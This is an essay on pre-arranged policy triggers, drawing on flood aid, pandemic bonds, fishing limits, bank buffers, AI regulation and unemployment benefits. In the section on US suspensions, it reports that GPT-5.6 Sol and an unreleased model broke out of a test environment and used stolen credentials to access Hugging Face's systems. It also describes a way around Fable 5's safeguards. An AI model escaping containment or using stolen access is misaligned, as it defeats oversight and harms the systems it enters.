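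The trigger was also easy to agree on because a false alarm would have done little harm. If the flood had not come, very poor families would still have received enough money for two weeks of food.

### The World Bank's pandemic facility

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola epidemic to get money quickly to the poorest countries. In 2017 it sold bonds to investors and made similar contracts with insurers, which together provided up to $425 million of cover. According to the Gulf Times, the bonds paid 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. If an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries.

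The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the trigger conditions for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. There had to be at least 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in the developing countries the World Bank serves, and at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Over 20% of cases had to be confirmed. AIR Worldwide, an independent company that models catastrophes, also had to judge that cases in those developing countries were growing exponentially.

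| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization learns of cases in Wuhan |
| 3 March 2020 | The World Bank announces up to $14 billion of other Covid support |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 17 April | AIR Worldwide reports that the outbreak has met every condition |
| 27 April | The facility's steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
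| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them |

The contract's terms caused most of the delay. The steering body allocated the money 118 days after the first report from Wuhan, and 84 of those days were a compulsory 12-week wait. The growth test then needed two weeks of data and a few days of calculation, and an earlier calculation had found that the outbreak didn't qualify. Meanwhile, the World Bank had announced a package about 70 times as large without any trigger (Bretton Woods Project, 2020).

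The payout for Covid-19 was also capped at $195.84 million, less than half of the $425 million in total cover. A coronavirus could trigger all $150 million of the riskier cover but only a sixth of the $275 million in the safer class, about $46 million.

The Bank argues that the money came early in the pandemic for the countries concerned. When the outbreak met the conditions, the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the total. The payout also exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But countries that tested few people would have reported few cases, so 0.62% probably understates how far the virus had spread. A payout larger than the premiums can also come too late to help with an early response.

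The facility's insurance had already failed to pay out for Ebola, the disease that inspired the facility. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but too few people died in a second country to trigger a payment. The facility also had a smaller cash fund, which the steering body could use at its discretion. The fund provided $50 million for that outbreak, and transfers took only days once the steering body approved them.

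The conditions were strict partly because investors, who stood to lose their money, needed conditions that a third party could check and that a small outbreak would not meet. Such conditions tend to be based on deaths that have already happened. The Jamuna trigger used a forecast, so it could release money before the damage. The World Bank did not renew the insurance in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

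### Fishing limits and bank buffers

Although the pandemic facility might suggest that discretion works better than rules, fisheries and banking give some evidence for rules, because officials in both fields know they should act early but face strong pressure not to.

A harvest control rule sets the allowable catch from the estimated size of a fish stock. Managers on the US West Coast use a "40-10" rule for many bottom-dwelling fish. If the stock is above 40% of the size it would have without fishing, boats can take the normal catch. Below 40%, the limit falls in a straight line to zero at 10%. At 25%, boats can take half of what they could at 40%.

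A rule of this kind covers the Alaska pollock fishery, one of the world's largest. As the stock shrank, managers cut the catch limit from about 1.5 million tonnes in 2006 to 815,000 in 2009, despite the cost to the industry. The stock recovered, and the limit rose to about 1.25 million tonnes in 2011. Since 2006, American law has also barred the regional councils that set catch limits from exceeding their scientists' recommendations.

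Canada had no binding rule for the northern cod off Newfoundland. Government scientists advised a catch limit of about 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but ministers, worried about jobs, chose 235,000. The government closed the fishery in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

These two stocks don't prove that rules work. Pollock recovered partly because several good years produced many young fish. In the 1980s, Canada's scientists badly overestimated the number of cod, so a rule that used their figures would have allowed too much fishing until late in the decade. But the rule would have cut the catch once the scientists corrected their estimate, whereas ministers hesitated.

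After the 2008 crisis, international regulators agreed that banks should build up extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, while lending booms, so that regulators could release it in a downturn. They also agreed a guide for setting the buffer, based on the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far the ratio of total lending to GDP is above its long-run trend. The recommended buffer is zero at a gap of 2 percentage points or less, 1.25% of risk-weighted assets at 6 points, and 2.5% at 10 or more. Each country's regulator decides whether to follow the guide.

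Many acted late or never. When Covid-19 arrived, the United States had never raised its buffer above zero, although Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, had voted to do so in 2019. Germany ordered its first buffer, of only 0.25%, in mid-2019. It was due to take effect in July 2020, but the regulator cancelled it in March. Britain did better, with a 1% buffer that the Bank of England cut to zero on 11 March 2020 so that banks could keep lending.

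Strictly following the guide could also have required banks to hold more capital in the middle of the 2020 slump, because the sharp fall in GDP pushed up the ratio of credit to GDP. A sensible combination is a rule for building up the buffer and discretion to release it. The Bank of England now treats 2% as the normal rate, so that the buffer is in place before anyone spots a boom.

### What the working triggers had in common

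| | Bangladesh floods | Pandemic facility | Alaska pollock | Capital buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable condition | Forecast river level | Deaths, spread and case growth | Estimated size of the stock | Credit-to-GDP gap, as a guide |
| Money in place | UN emergency fund | Investors' money | None needed | Banks usually have a year to find it |
| Named actor | WFP | Steering body | Regional council and federal agency | National regulator |
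| Rehearsed action | Five years of preparation | Never used before | Repeated every year | Rarely used |
| Decision still to make once the condition is met | None | How to divide the money | Whether to cut further | Whether to act at all |

The pandemic facility shows that money, a clear condition and a named actor aren't enough if the condition is met too late. The capital buffer shows that an early indicator has little effect if officials may ignore it. The Center for Global Development credits the speed of the Bangladesh pilot to its pre-arranged money and triggers, which meant that no one had to prove people were suffering before raising funds. After Exercise Cygnus, by contrast, officials had to find money to act on each lesson.

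Four cases can't show which feature matters most, and they are all easier than AI. Rivers, for example, have gauges, and floods happen often enough to test the forecasts. A legislature can vote once on a rule, cap its cost and keep the power to repeal it, which addresses the objection that elected politicians should decide on large sums at the time, with the facts in front of them. Repealing the rule then takes a public vote, whereas under most arrangements politicians can fail to act without one.

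These features give a quick test of the hypothetical promise to give a testing institute another £30 million if the results of cheap and expensive tests of AI models diverged too far. The promise would pass if the finance ministry had already put the money in a reserve, someone other than the institute measured the gap, and the institute had job candidates and computing contracts ready.

### AI laws oblige companies, not governments

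None of the laws that require AI companies to publish safety frameworks obliges the government itself to act when a model becomes dangerous.

| Law | What large developers must do | What the government must do when a model crosses a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Nothing |
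| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report such incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and, from 2028, pay for yearly independent audits | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents | Nothing, though the European Commission may restrict or recall a model |

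California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, which makes the company's promises harder to ignore, but the developer still chooses the thresholds and can revise them. New York came closer to setting a limit itself when its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

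The EU has the strongest powers. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to define levels of risk and the safeguards for each, as a way of complying with the AI Act. The act also sets a numerical trigger by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and takes on extra duties. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission may decide not to act.

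Tech Policy Press explains why computing power is a useful first screen for AI models but a poor definition of danger. Officials can measure it and know it before training starts. But a company can stay just under the threshold, better algorithms make the threshold less meaningful each year, and further training that uses little computing power can add dangerous abilities. Tech Policy Press recommends pairing any threshold with tests of the model, incident reports and a way to update the criteria.

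The United States has a federal threshold, but it is secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licences. It therefore has a named actor and a condition that at least people with security clearance can observe, but it doesn't require anyone to act when a model meets that condition.

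Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a hacking test would show attackers what to look for and companies what to train for. But the government could publish the consequences of crossing the threshold, and how long each step should take, without revealing the test.

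### How Washington suspended Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6

Ten days after the executive order, the US government took much stronger action without using any of these mechanisms. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available to a limited group of customers. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

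Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this method had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

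Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have had evidence they could not share. But no published rule stated what kind of failure would justify a suspension, how long it would last or what would end it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular advanced model. An analysis in the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for AI model weights, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

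The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The conditions for ending the suspension therefore came out of negotiations while the models were offline.

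GPT-5.6 got similar treatment before its general release. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited the model to about 20 organisations that officials had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved anything, because "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI had agreed to the delay but, DW reports, did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

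Discretion was slow with bank buffers, but the government acted on Fable 5 soon after it learned of the problem. The weakness here was inconsistency. In July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to access the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the breach at length and mentions no government order against GPT-5.6 Sol. The cases differ, since the breach happened during an internal test, and officials may have acted privately. Still, a company watching both cases would struggle to predict which failures lead to a suspension.

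A rule could have let the government act almost as fast. For example, a law could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 14 days if government testers confirmed that a flaw gave users a dangerous ability that no other public model offered. To extend the suspension, officials would have to give a judge written reasons. On Anthropic's account, the flaw in Fable 5 would not have met the condition for a suspension. If the government had stronger evidence, it could have shown it to the judge in secret. Just Security argues that the administration can't create a permit system without authority from a law, so Congress would have to pass such a rule. Anthropic has said it supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a clear process set by statute.

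The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the August framework is voluntary in name only. After the June export order, a company that declined to join would have reason to worry about another. If so, the government has a licensing system in practice, without the published standards and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

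### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

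Detailed press accounts of the accord mention no capability threshold, deadline or penalty. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards but set no date for finishing them. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the board committee would have to ensure the company fixed them, but nothing would stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. The text also says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but gives no criteria for deciding when.

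Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

For some risks, a permanent duty is better than a trigger, because an auditor who is always present doesn't depend on a signal that may be late or ambiguous. However, Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of the accord's practices and that their controls don't always work. The signatories could make the accord much stronger by setting a date for each company to publish its first external audit.

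### Automatic support if AI raises unemployment

Unemployment is the AI risk for which governments have the most experience with triggers. Since 1970 the United States has had a permanent programme that gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state meets set criteria, without a new vote by Congress. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar trigger for automatic payments to households. Payments would start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

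In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that governments closely measure AI's effects on work and wages, and set thresholds at which extra support would start automatically. The support could include larger unemployment benefits, cash payments, training vouchers and insurance against lower wages, and it would phase out as conditions improved. OpenAI left the choice of measures and thresholds to policymakers. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas sorted by how badly AI disrupts work. It included aid for displaced workers modelled on the American programme for people who lost jobs to imports.

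US Trade Adjustment Assistance shows the difficulty of tying a trigger to the cause of job losses. Groups of workers had to apply to the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed to their job losses before anyone got help. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder, because employers have several reasons for most cuts and may prefer to name whichever sounds best to investors. A trigger based on unemployment from any cause would avoid the investigation. It would also pay out in ordinary recessions, which would cost more but give officials practice in running the programme.

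Existing formulas would still miss some of the damage because they are triggered by sudden rises. If AI raised unemployment by 0.03 percentage points every month, the rate would rise by only about 0.36 points over 12 months. It would never meet Sahm's condition, even though unemployment would be 1.8 points higher after five years. The American benefits formula has the same weakness because it compares a state's unemployment with the previous two years. After the 2008 recession, some states were about to lose the extra weeks of benefits while unemployment was still high, so Congress let them compare with an earlier year.

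A government could add a second condition with a fixed baseline, such as unemployment one percentage point above its 2026 average. In the example, unemployment would reach that level after about 33 months.

National figures can also hide heavy losses in a few occupations. If AI put 500,000 Americans out of work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. A trigger for retraining or wage insurance would therefore need figures for each occupation. Many of the first people affected may not appear in benefit claims, since freelancers and graduates looking for a first job usually don't qualify. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs. These reports would be a useful signpost, but a poor trigger for payments if companies choose how to label each layoff.

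False alarms are a smaller worry. The Sahm rule gave one in July 2024, when unemployment rose partly because more people had started looking for work. No recession followed. Automatic payments that summer would have cost money without doing much harm. A cautious government could start with a small payment and increase it if unemployment kept rising.

A trigger's rule for stopping matters as much as its rule for starting. In March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The law set a fixed end date, so the extra money stopped in late July, when unemployment was above 10% and Congress could not agree on a replacement. If the law had tied the payments to the unemployment rate, they would have continued until jobs returned.
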